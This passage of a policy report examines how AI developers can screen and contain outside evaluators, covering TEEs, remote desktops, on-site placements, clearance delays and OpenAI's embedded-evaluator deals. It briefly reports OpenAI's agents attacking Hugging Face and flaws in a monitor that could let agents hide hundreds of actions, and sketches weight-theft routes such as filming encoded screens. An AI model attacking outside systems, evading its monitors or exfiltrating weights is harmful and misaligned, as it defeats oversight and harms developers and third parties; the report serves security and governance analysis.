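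The disqualifiers would also miss most spies. Linwei Ding had no conviction when Google hired him, and China is not on the list of states that sponsor terrorism. Ana Montes was in a restricted category, because she worked for Cuba while the US government listed it as a sponsor of terrorism, but the FBI could have learned that she worked for Cuba only from other intelligence. The agencies can also refuse suspected foreign agents, but only if somebody already suspects the person and tells the agencies. A colleague did report Montes, as Tier 1 laboratories must now encourage staff to do, but she kept her access.

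## How secure environments reduce the need for vetting

Besides using the checks described so far to predict what a researcher will do, a developer can limit what the researcher is able to do. The less a researcher can take away or change without being noticed, the less the developer needs to know about them beforehand. Similarly, a library asks much less of readers who view rare manuscripts in a supervised reading room than of a museum that wants to borrow one.

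A developer can also test a secure environment, for example by hiring a specialist to try to smuggle a file out and seeing whether anyone notices. Vetting is hard to test, because an honest applicant and a patient spy may look identical in a background check. A good environment also protects against careless researchers and thieves with a stolen login.

The table shows the four main arrangements. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that hides data even from the machine's operator. Side channels are indirect clues to hidden data, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses.

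| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Who checks the output | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Requests or code, which the developer runs on its own servers | Scores, graphs and other results | Software that limits size and type, with a reviewer for unusual requests | The model's architecture; an imitation built from many answers |
| On-site work | The researcher, without their own devices | Notes and reports that the developer approves | The developer's staff | Whatever the researcher remembers |
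| Locked-down remote desktop | Keystrokes, and files after inspection | A picture of the screen, and files after inspection | Staff who review each file | Photographs of the screen, handwritten notes, memory |
| TEE | Encrypted weights from the developer and encrypted tests from the evaluator | Only the results both sides agreed to release | Both sides, by approving the program beforehand | Flaws in the program, side channels, physical attacks on the chip |

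### Running a researcher's code without handing over the weights

Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal from OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. A researcher writes code using a mock version of the model, and the developer runs that code on the real one. The developer's software could let the code read activations and train a small classifier on them, but prevent it from copying weights into the results.

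The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already offers something similar for large open-weight models. Researchers write code that reads or edits a model's activations, and the project runs it on its own machines. The project is good evidence that researchers can work this way, but it doesn't show that the method would prevent theft, because anyone can already download these models.

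Researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager in 2023 disagreed about whether an interface could support interpretability work. One said the work required "full code access to the model in some complicated way". Another thought researchers could map what different parts of a model do without seeing the numbers inside. A more pessimistic interviewee said that even such a map would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

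Some of this information can leak from the answers alone. At its last step, a typical language model multiplies an internal list of *d* numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for each word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The vocabulary might have 100,000 entries, while *d*, the model's width, is only a few thousand, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same *d* patterns. An attacker who collects more than *d* lists can find *d* by counting the independent patterns in them (the rank of the matrix they form). In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this method on commercial models and also recovered the final matrix, up to a mathematical transformation. Charnock and colleagues cite this attack as a risk of giving evaluators log-probabilities.

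The attack recovered one layer, but a whole model is much harder to steal through an interface that limits the size of results. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend restricting bandwidth for this reason. If a model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and a researcher can receive 100 megabytes a day, smuggling out the weights would take almost 14 years. But a million 500-word answers, enough to help train an imitation, take up only about three gigabytes, which the researcher could receive in a month. To guard against this kind of copying, the developer has to monitor what the researcher asks and how often.

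### Working at the developer's offices

Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation to every remote arrangement because it gives the developer full control over access to the weights and training data. Yet they called it "currently unfeasible", mainly because of the obstacles to inspections across borders. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, and governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying. Tlaie and Farrell thought voluntary visits were already possible and hoped these would lead to compulsory ones.

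Voluntary visits have since become more common and given visitors deeper access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI escorted the visitors and gave them devices that "never left the premises". They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

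Longer placements have followed. Apollo Research is due to spend four months inside OpenAI, on terms that let the company withhold some information, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and promises it access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But the obstacle that Tlaie and Farrell identified remains, because no international body can require a company to admit foreign inspectors.

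Company laptops and escorts make it hard to leave with files, but a visitor who reads training code for three months will still learn which methods worked and which failed, and may use that knowledge later without meaning to. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies handle a similar problem in mergers with "clean teams", whose members can see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An evaluation organisation could likewise keep someone who had seen OpenAI's training code away from work for OpenAI's competitors for a year, though a small organisation might have nobody else to send.

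On-site work can also limit the research. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details. More time on site would have let the investigators read more of the material themselves.

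### Locked-down remote desktops

A remote desktop lets the researcher work from home or a university office. Their computer only displays a picture of a desktop running on the developer's server and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The developer turns off copying, printing and internet access on the server, and staff inspect any file the researcher wants to bring in or take out. Brundage and colleagues describe digital "clean rooms" of this kind, where companies analyse confidential information before a merger.

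The developer can't control the room where the researcher works, so the researcher can photograph the screen, or a relative can read it over their shoulder. This matters little if the screen shows a graph but a great deal if it shows the recipe for training the model.

A researcher who can both open the weight files and run their own programs could even copy the weights by filming the screen. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels. A program could encode the file by turning each pixel black or white, changing the picture ten times a second while a phone films it. In theory this would transfer 2.6 megabytes a second, enough to copy a 500-gigabyte model in little more than two days. Compression and blurred footage would slow the copying, perhaps to weeks. The developer can prevent this by letting the researcher's programs run the model but not open its files.

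### Trusted execution environments

A TEE can protect both sides from each other. It encrypts data in memory, so not even the machine's operating system can read it. But the people sending secrets to a distant TEE need to know that it is genuine and running the right program. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how they find out, through a process called remote attestation:

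1. The user sends the machine a random number.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and settings it has loaded. Changing any part of the program changes the fingerprint.
3. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and the random number.
4. The user checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the fingerprint matches the approved program, and that the random number is the one they sent. A fresh number prevents anyone from replaying an old report.

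In a model evaluation, the developer can release the weights to the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the evaluator can send its questions there. The evaluator doesn't see the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train its model to answer them.

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell thought TEEs were the most promising way to keep evaluation data private, but it was unknown whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes its early pilot with staff from Anthropic and AISI, which tested an open-source model on a biology dataset that AISI hosted. Using that model instead of Anthropic's own avoided the question of scale. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues noted that such tests had still covered only small models that were not in commercial use.

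In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test on one of its own commercial models. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), the team ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an Nvidia H100 chip on Google's cloud, using private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The partners included Singapore's AI Safety Institute and MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the benchmark. This is an advance, but Flash Lite is a small, cheap model by Google's standards. The largest models run across many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that results from a trusted execution environment (TEE) on one chip might give auditors too little information.

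The pilot also required the benchmark's owners to trust that Google would not tamper with its own hardware to read their questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the cloud provider must still protect the chips from physical attack, and in the pilot Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. A neutral host would solve that problem, but Google would then have to trust the host with its weights.

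If an evaluator's staff test a model inside a TEE, they never see the weights and can't steal them, so the developer has little reason to investigate their debts or foreign relatives. But the developer also can't see their prompts, so it wouldn't notice someone asking a helpful-only model how to attack a power station, as it could through an ordinary API. This is a small problem if only test scores leave the TEE. If the evaluator receives the model's full answers, the developer needs to know more about the evaluator than it would with an API it can monitor.

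TEEs also suit fixed tests better than exploratory research, because both sides have to approve each new program. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

### Where screening fits among RUSI's controls

The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues recommends controls for seven risks and divides them into technical measures, procedures and contract terms. It makes the developer responsible for all the technical measures, and developers and evaluators jointly responsible for almost everything else. The table gives the main examples.

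| Risk | Technical controls | Procedural controls | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | TEEs, watermarked outputs, environments that block exports | Session logs, API limits, security screening of personnel | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separate systems, APIs limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | No collecting of answers for distillation |
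| Safety bypass | Sandboxed fine-tuning | Time limits on testing, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure agreements |
| Weaponisation | Tiers of access based on clearance or the evaluation's scope | Vetting of third parties | Prompt reporting of dangerous capabilities, protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | TEEs, secure handling environments | Security training | Duty to report incidents |
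| Credential compromise | Hardware security keys, minimal privileges | Training, monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment of the evaluator, notice of breaches |
| Access persistence | Logins that expire automatically | Regular access reviews, checklists for departures | End dates for access |

Checks on individuals clearly appear in only two rows, model theft and weaponisation. This makes sense because both usually involve someone who intends harm, and vetting is largely an attempt to find such people. The controls for the other risks work much the same whoever the researcher is.

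Hurel and colleagues don't estimate how far one control can replace another, so the list doesn't establish that a developer with a good trusted execution environment (TEE) can skip screening. The table also has no row for model manipulation, although they count it among their main risks. Giving each project its own disposable copy of the model would address most of that risk.

Secure environments also create jobs that need vetting, because someone has to review the files that leave, set the size limits and hold the administrator's password. Like AISI's security engineer, an administrator could do more damage than any single researcher, so a developer with 40 outside researchers and three administrators might do better to spend most of its vetting budget on the administrators.

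### How statistical agencies do it

Government statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. Economists and health researchers want to study individual tax, census and medical records, which the agencies have promised to keep confidential. In the early 2000s, Felix Ritchie and others at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) developed a framework called the Five Safes, which many agencies now use. It divides a decision about access into five questions:

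- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: will the researchers use it properly?
- Safe settings: does the environment prevent unauthorised use?
- Safe data: has the agency removed names and other details the project doesn't need?
- Safe outputs: could the published results reveal anything about an individual?

Screening falls under "safe people", and an agency can screen less strictly if it has strong answers to the other four questions. Under Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, an accredited researcher generally needs a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics, or several years of quantitative research experience. Applicants also take a training course, pass a test, sign a declaration and agree to appear on a public register. The standard criteria do not include a criminal records check or a security clearance. Accreditation lasts five years, and anyone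 who unlawfully discloses the data faces up to two years in prison.

The ONS can ask so little because it controls how researchers use the data. They work in its Secure Research Service, a locked-down remote desktop, from a secure room or an approved organisation. They can't download the records, and staff check every result before releasing it. Staff also have to consider what results reveal in combination. Suppose one table gives the average salary of 12 people as £40,000 and another gives the average for 11 of them as £39,000. Neither reveals an individual's salary, but anyone with both can work out that the missing person earns £51,000 (12 × 40,000 − 11 × 39,000). Similarly, the log-probabilities from a single answer are harmless, but someone who collects them from many answers can work out a model's width.

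The US Census Bureau vets researchers more strictly. Outside researchers must obtain Special Sworn Status, which makes them subject to the same confidentiality law as the bureau's employees. They provide fingerprints, undergo a background investigation and swear to protect the data for life. Anyone who breaks the oath can face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Foreign citizens can apply, but must normally have lived in the United States for three of the past five years. The check often takes two or three months, in addition to a project review that can take several more. Most researchers then work in a guarded computer room at one of about 30 research data centres, and officials still review their results.

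Britain and the United States therefore protect similar records in similar ways but demand very different checks. The American check exists mainly because federal rules treat a researcher with sworn status much like a temporary employee. A secure environment makes light vetting possible, but an agency may still vet heavily out of legal duty or habit. AI developers have no such duty to vet outside researchers, so they could follow the British example, although they would have to rely on contracts instead of the criminal penalties that back the ONS's rules.

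Outputs from research on AI models would be harder to check than statistics. Statistical agencies have long-established rules, such as refusing to release figures based on only a few people. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether a graph of a model's activations reveals a trade secret, and a cautious reviewer without rules will tend to refuse or delay.

### One project, two arrangements

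Suppose a researcher at a British university wants to know whether a closed model recognises tests even when its output doesn't mention them. She has 10,000 prompts, half from safety tests and half from ordinary use, each about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). At one layer of the model, the activations for each token are a list of 8,192 numbers. She plans to train a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the model is probably treating the prompt as a test. If the probe works on new prompts, she will remove the pattern it detects from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

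The activations for all five million tokens take up about 82 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The finished probe takes up 16 kilobytes, and its accuracy scores fit on a page.

Under a research interface, she writes her code on an open-weight model at her university and sends it to the developer. The 82 gigabytes stay on the developer's servers, and she receives the scores and perhaps the probe. She will learn the model's width, which the developer may accept. The developer needs to verify her identity, tie her account to a hardware key, check sanctions lists and export rules, and ask the university to confirm her post. It should also ask who funds the project. A search of her criminal record or finances would add very little, because she can't access anything worth selling.

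In the other arrangement, she works at the developer's offices for three months. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a similar role for Goodfire, an interpretability company whose researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training. She can look at the activations directly, change her plan quickly and ask the engineers why a layer behaves oddly. She can't take the files home, but she will leave knowing a good deal about how the company trains its models.

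The developer would therefore need to ask about other jobs, consulting contracts, shares in competitors and any offer from a rival. It should also speak to people who have worked with her, and she would have to sign a confidentiality agreement. If she will see controlled technology, her citizenship may determine whether the developer needs an export licence. A basic criminal records check might be reasonable where the law allows it, as it would be for an employee with the same access. She would not need anything like a security clearance, because she still couldn't take the weights with her.

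On-site work gives the developer more control over its files but requires more screening, because the researcher learns more. The interface is enough for the experiment as planned. But if the probe turns out to have learned something trivial, such as the formal style of test questions, she will have to send new code for every idea, which is frustrating. The developer could then invite her on site for a week to sort this out, and do the extra checks only at that point. By then it would have months of logs of her work through the interface, which are better evidence of how she handles access than a clean criminal record.

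## What screening costs in delay and lost researchers

Even researchers who work in a secure environment must pass some checks, which take time. An evaluator still waiting for approval when a company releases its model can no longer affect the release, and a researcher who expects months of questions may choose another subject. Government clearances are the best-documented source of such delays. Most AI projects don't need them, but classified tests do. Clearance records also suggest what would happen if developers required clearances for deep access or created equally elaborate checks.

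### How long clearances take

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), UK Security Vetting (UKSV) aimed to complete 85% of Counter-Terrorist Checks (CTC) and Security Checks (SC) within 25 days, and 85% of Developed Vetting (DV), which gives access to TOP SECRET material, within 95 days.

The government won't give average times for UKSV's vetting. When an MP asked for the latest average at each level, Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, replied that UKSV was meeting its targets and declined to comment further (Parallel Parliament, *Vetting*, 2025). In April 2026 he also declined to give the longest recent wait, saying that detailed data could reveal how the safeguards work (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026). This is a weak reason for withholding averages. Australia's vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), publishes processing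 times for each level, including 21 days over the past year for its Baseline check and 70 for Negative Vetting 1, which covers SECRET material.

The National Audit Office's figures are old, but they show how badly a vetting service can slow down. UKSV finished more than 86% of new DV cases within 95 days in 2019–20, but only 34% between April and November 2022. The share taking longer than 180 days rose from under 4% to 30%. These figures exclude time when a case was with an outside organisation, so actual waits were longer. The department that wants the person may then take more time to decide. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, took another 12 days on average, according to its *Developed Vetting (DV) clearance applications* (2024).

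In the United States, a new Top Secret clearance for contractors' staff takes an average of 243 days and a Secret clearance 197, according to the latest Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a job site for people with clearances. Adjudication, when officials decide whether to grant the clearance, takes longer than the investigation, accounting for 126 of the 243 days and 117 of the 197. An AI developer could create a similar delay by hiring a fast screening firm but leaving one busy manager to review its reports.

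The table adds a British estimate from the Institute for Government and an American one from *Security Clearance Process*, a U.S. Intelligence Community recruitment page.

| Clearance | Public figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK: BPSS (basic pre-employment check) | Weeks or less | The employer's checks |
| UK: CTC and SC | Target: 85% within 25 days | UKSV's work only |
| UK: DV | Target: 85% within 95 days, but can take over six months | The target covers UKSV's work only |
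| US: Secret, for contractors | 197 days on average | The whole process, all cases |
| US: Top Secret, for contractors | 243 days on average | The whole process, all cases |
| US: jobs at intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months on average | The whole process, including a polygraph at some agencies |

The American averages look worse than earlier ones partly because officials used to leave out the slowest 10% of cases. Calculated the old way, the averages for the last three months of 2025 were 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Comparisons over longer periods are also unreliable. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found in December 2025 that much of the data published for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took.

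DCSA's investigations for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret clearance, averaged 82 days in April to June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The fastest 90% averaged 67 days, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days, since (82 − 0.9 × 67) ÷ 0.1 = 217. For moderate-risk posts, which include those with Secret clearance, the average was 57 days overall and 49 days for the fastest 90%, so the slowest tenth averaged about 129 days. These times don't include adjudication.

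The wait may soon grow again. DCSA's unfinished investigations rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in the same three months, and the council warned that this could slow the work.

### Short projects and six-person teams

Outside work on AI models often takes less time than getting a clearance. Charnock and colleagues treat 20 working days, or four weeks, as the minimum for an evaluation. If an evaluator applied for an SC on the first day, the wait would take up most or all of that time even if UKSV met its 25-day target. The average Secret clearance for an American contractor takes seven times as long as a four-week evaluation.

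There is even less time for screening after an incident. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outside investigators spent six days at the company. If they had first needed new Top Secret clearances, an average wait would have delayed their start until about March 2027.

Apollo Research's placement at OpenAI is for six people over four months, and an average Secret clearance would take over two months longer than that. Even a much quicker private check would waste much of the placement if the dates were fixed. If the developer took two months to approve the team and gave its members nothing to do in the meantime, 12 of the placement's 24 person-months would be lost.

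A team is also more likely to be delayed than any one of its members. If the cases of a six-person team are independent, the chance that none falls in the slowest tenth is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Almost half of such teams would therefore have at least one member waiting for one of the slowest investigations.

In Britain, the delay depends heavily on the state of the vetting service. In 2019–20, UKSV finished 93% of new DV cases within 120 days, roughly the length of Apollo Research's placement. At that rate, a team of six would have about a 65% chance of all being ready within 120 days. In 2022, UKSV finished only 44% within 120 days, which would cut the team's chance to below 1%.

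Real cases aren't fully independent, because colleagues may share a problem, such as years spent in a country that is slow to answer enquiries. Some teams would therefore get through together, while others would all wait. This makes 53% too pessimistic for the whole team, but it also raises the chance that nobody is ready.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by nominating more people than it needs. If each candidate again has a 90% chance of being ready on time, there is a 96% chance that at least six out of eight will be. A team of six with no spare candidates has an 89% chance of starting on time if it can begin with five members. But both approaches work only when people can replace one another. If the person still waiting is the only one who can analyse activations, the team may have to drop that part of the project. Spare candidates also have to give personal information for access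 they may never get.

The delay caused by thorough vetting is much easier to justify for permanent staff at a government institute than for a doctoral student with one project or a small organisation whose next contract is uncertain. A DV clearance normally lasts seven years and an SC up to ten, so someone who tests models throughout that time loses little by waiting once at the start.

### People who withdraw or never apply

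The National Audit Office reported that UK Security Vetting was recording more Developed Vetting cancellations in 2022–23 as applicants found other jobs. Between October 2020 and October 2022, 33 of 62 pieces of ministerial correspondence about vetting concerned delayed clearances or their effect on jobs and recruitment.

Processing times may not reflect this loss. UKSV's targets measure the cases it completes, so an applicant who gives up after three months and joins a private company probably never counts as a late case. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) records an MP asking in December 2025 how vetting delays affected recruitment, and Jarvis pointing out that UKSV had met its targets since April 2024. UKSV could have met those targets whether it lost many applicants or very few.

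The Performance Accountability Council says that many qualified candidates have given up on US government work because of vetting, although it doesn't estimate how many. It plans to start collecting survey data from applicants in December 2027. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency will run the survey as part of the background investigation, so the survey will probably miss people who saw the requirements and never applied.

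All this evidence combines many occupations, so it can't show whether AI or cybersecurity specialists withdraw more often than other applicants. They may well, because private companies compete for them and can hire them without a clearance. But an unfilled technical post is poor evidence that vetting put people off. UKSV itself estimated that it was short of 68 digital staff, and it thought the main obstacle was the pay and conditions it could offer.

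Fear of the questions may deter some people from applying, however quickly officials process the forms. The Institute for Government reports criticism that DV has made Britain's intelligence agencies less diverse, partly because people don't know what it involves. A parliamentary committee also found that most vetting officers were white, middle-aged men whose experiences shaped their approach. UKSV has since published explanations and short videos about subjects that worry applicants, such as money problems and sexuality. It is hard to tell whether these have helped, because nobody regularly collects data on the diversity of clearance holders.

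The closest evidence on scientists is Xie and colleagues' survey of Chinese-origin academics and the study of anthrax and Ebola research, but neither shows how many people background checks alone drove away.

An AI developer could easily collect better evidence from its own programme by recording when each applicant started, withdrew or received a decision, and asking those who withdrew for their reasons. Evaluators such as METR could also tell it how many suitable colleagues did not want their names put forward. A few dozen applicants would be too few for statistics, but it would still be useful to know if three people gave the same reason.

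### Researchers whom citizenship rules exclude

Exclusion is a bigger problem than delay, because American clearances generally go only to citizens. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that, as of July 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. The figure may include Americans who went abroad for a degree, and Just Security, which cites it, does not explain how the centre decided who was a leading researcher.

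The share of researchers at leading AI conferences who took their first degree in China rose from 29% to 38% in the five years to 2024, according to MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker. In the same data, 72% of China-educated AI researchers work at American institutions. A first degree from China is only a rough guide to nationality, but the rise suggests that a citizenship rule would affect more people now than five years ago.

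A citizenship requirement would change who could do the work even if only a modest share of suitable evaluators were non-citizens. Suppose a third of them lack American citizenship. A team of six chosen for skill alone would then consist entirely of citizens about 9% of the time, since (2/3)⁶ is 0.088. An organization could still assemble an all-citizen team by selecting for citizenship, but it would often have to leave out the person who knew most about the problem.

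AISI usually expects people seeking the higher clearances to have lived in the UK for some years, so a new arrival can wait longer to meet that expectation than for UKSV to process the clearance.

### Fast lanes and temporary access

British departments can mark up to 3% of their vetting requests as priorities. Until April 2022, UKSV aimed to finish 95% of priority DV cases within 30 days, but did so in only 23 of 60 months. It then lowered the target to 90%, and the National Audit Office reported that it had met the new target ever since. If officials can finish most priority DV cases in about a month, much of the wait for ordinary cases must be time in a queue.

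Moving some people up the queue makes others wait longer. When UKSV gave priority to new DV cases in 2022, their average time fell from 177 days in April to 98 in November, while the average for renewals rose from 190 days to 255. UKSV also postponed many other renewals by a year, which it recognised as a security risk. Prioritising 50 AI evaluators would have little effect on others, because they would make up about 0.3% of the 17,900 DV requests that UKSV received in a typical year. But if UKSV gave other professions priority too, the priority queue would soon slow down.

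Adding staff is the more lasting remedy. *Vetting better*, by UKSV's chief executive (Dreghorn 2024), describes how the agency recruited heavily in 2023, borrowed a team from the tax authority and collected more written testimony online. New DV cases were back on target by June 2023 and all other cases by the following spring. Dreghorn was describing her own agency's success, but ministers have continued to report that it meets its targets.

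The United States relies more on letting people start early. In a preliminary determination, officials check the applicant's form, fingerprints and the most useful records, and if nothing worries them, the person can begin work while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting don't have to wait for the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. From April to June 2026, preliminary determinations took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 days for high-risk ones.

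Contractors' staff depend on a separate arrangement called temporary eligibility, or interim clearance. According to Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide for employers on another clearance job board, it normally lasts no more than a year, non-citizens cannot have it, and officials can withdraw it without a right of appeal. These rules would normally apply to evaluators' staff if an agency sponsored them as contractors, so interim clearance would not help their non-citizen colleagues.

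Temporary access can also outlast its purpose. In January 2025, President Trump authorised interim Top Secret access for White House staff for up to six months while their background investigations were under way. Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* relays a report that one presidential aide, who may have had this access, worked at the White House for more than a year and repeatedly declined to start the normal clearance process. She has since received a clearance.

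An AI developer can set each temporary account to close on a fixed date unless someone records that the checks are complete. It should also limit temporary access to things it can take back, which rules out letting researchers download the model weights.

### Transfers, advance clearance and a reserve of experts

Someone who already has a clearance can sometimes move quickly. Within the Department of Defense, officials took no more than about two days to accept a person whom another part of the department had vetted. The council has no comparable figures for the rest of the government. The intelligence agencies warn on their recruitment page that an existing clearance may not speed up their process. ClearanceJobs reports complaints from contractors that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop an employee from moving to a new project, with no reliable date for a decision.

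Easy transfers benefit people who already hold a clearance. Jones, writing for a job board, argues that an employer in a hurry should often hire someone with a clearance instead of sponsoring someone without one. CAISI similarly asked for a cyber specialist who already held a Top Secret clearance. If every employer did this, few machine-learning researchers without a government background would ever get their first clearance.

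Clearing researchers before anyone needs them would avoid the delay, but American rules restrict it. Jones notes that contractors must keep requests to the minimum they need and may not build up a "cache of cleared employees". An organisation like METR therefore couldn't get clearances for 20 people in case an agency wanted six of them next year.

The restriction applies only to government clearances, so a developer could still run its own identity checks and ask about outside jobs months before a project. It would have to ask about outside jobs again shortly before access began, because a researcher might have taken a consulting contract in the meantime. European data protection law could also make the developer justify collecting someone's passport and employment history for a project that might never happen. A sensible compromise is to check in advance only those people whom an evaluator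 has named as likely to work on a project within the next few months.

The US government could keep its own pool. NSPM-11, the June 2026 order that offered AI companies help with vetting, also called for a reserve of outside AI experts. The Hugging Face attack came weeks later, too soon for a new reserve to have been much use. In a later emergency, a reserve would save time only if officials had cleared its members when they joined, because anyone not yet cleared would enter the same queue as everybody else. The citizenship rule would also keep many foreign researchers out of a reserve that required clearances.

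## Who does the screening

Developers can avoid the long wait for government clearances by screening researchers themselves. But a developer that screens its own evaluators has a say in who examines it. A government agency or an independent body could do the screening instead, although each has its own conflicts of interest.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI models. The company's list of what the assessors may see, depending on the evaluation, includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The table combines Mowshowitz's quotations with reporting by Mother Jones and ITPro.

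| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of flagged behaviour, some staff | OpenAI selects the staff |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Narrower than METR's own proposal of October |
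| Transluce | Gaps in the tests of model behaviour that OpenAI runs late in training | Models, safety documents and staff | OpenAI approves each of these in advance |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further detail | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research may study only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not because it is unfavourable to the company. The same principle applies to Apollo Research's two public reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, and Apollo Research may explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research can't publish what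 it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it can disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something.

These terms are better than the ones METR worked under in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its write-up of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation before publication (METR, 2026).

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that none of the four could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to talk to one another. She said only two seemed free to speak to employees at all. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who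 are not on the approved list.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. None of the terms that Mowshowitz and ITPro quote describes a background check, so outsiders can't tell whether approval involves a search of criminal records, questions about other clients or only a manager's review of a list of names.

### When a security check becomes a veto

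Suppose an evaluator nominates a researcher who has publicly called the developer's safety tests inadequate. The developer turns her down for security reasons and won't give details, because they might reveal how it screens people. The evaluator can't find out whether the developer discovered an undisclosed job or dislikes her opinions. It sends somebody else, so the developer has influenced the evaluation before it begins. Mother Jones gives no example of OpenAI refusing anyone.

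A company's veto can affect who is nominated even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to nominate people the company will like. The nearest evidence is about how evaluators wrote a report, rather than how they chose a team. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes how METR and Redwood Research wrote up their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they admitted that a fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redacting.

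Paying evaluators differently wouldn't remove this pressure. Apollo Research generally charges companies a market rate for its work. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and let it use their models for free. Much of METR's work would have been impossible without that access, whoever paid its salaries.

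Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. A few weeks before the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Either way, employees on the approved list may now be more careful about what they tell visiting evaluators.

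Developers still have good reasons to want a veto. If an evaluator copies a training method, the developer suffers the loss, and it usually knows best which files would harm it most if a rival got them. It also has duties to customers whose data may appear in its logs. A developer that had to admit anyone an evaluator nominated would probably show those people less.

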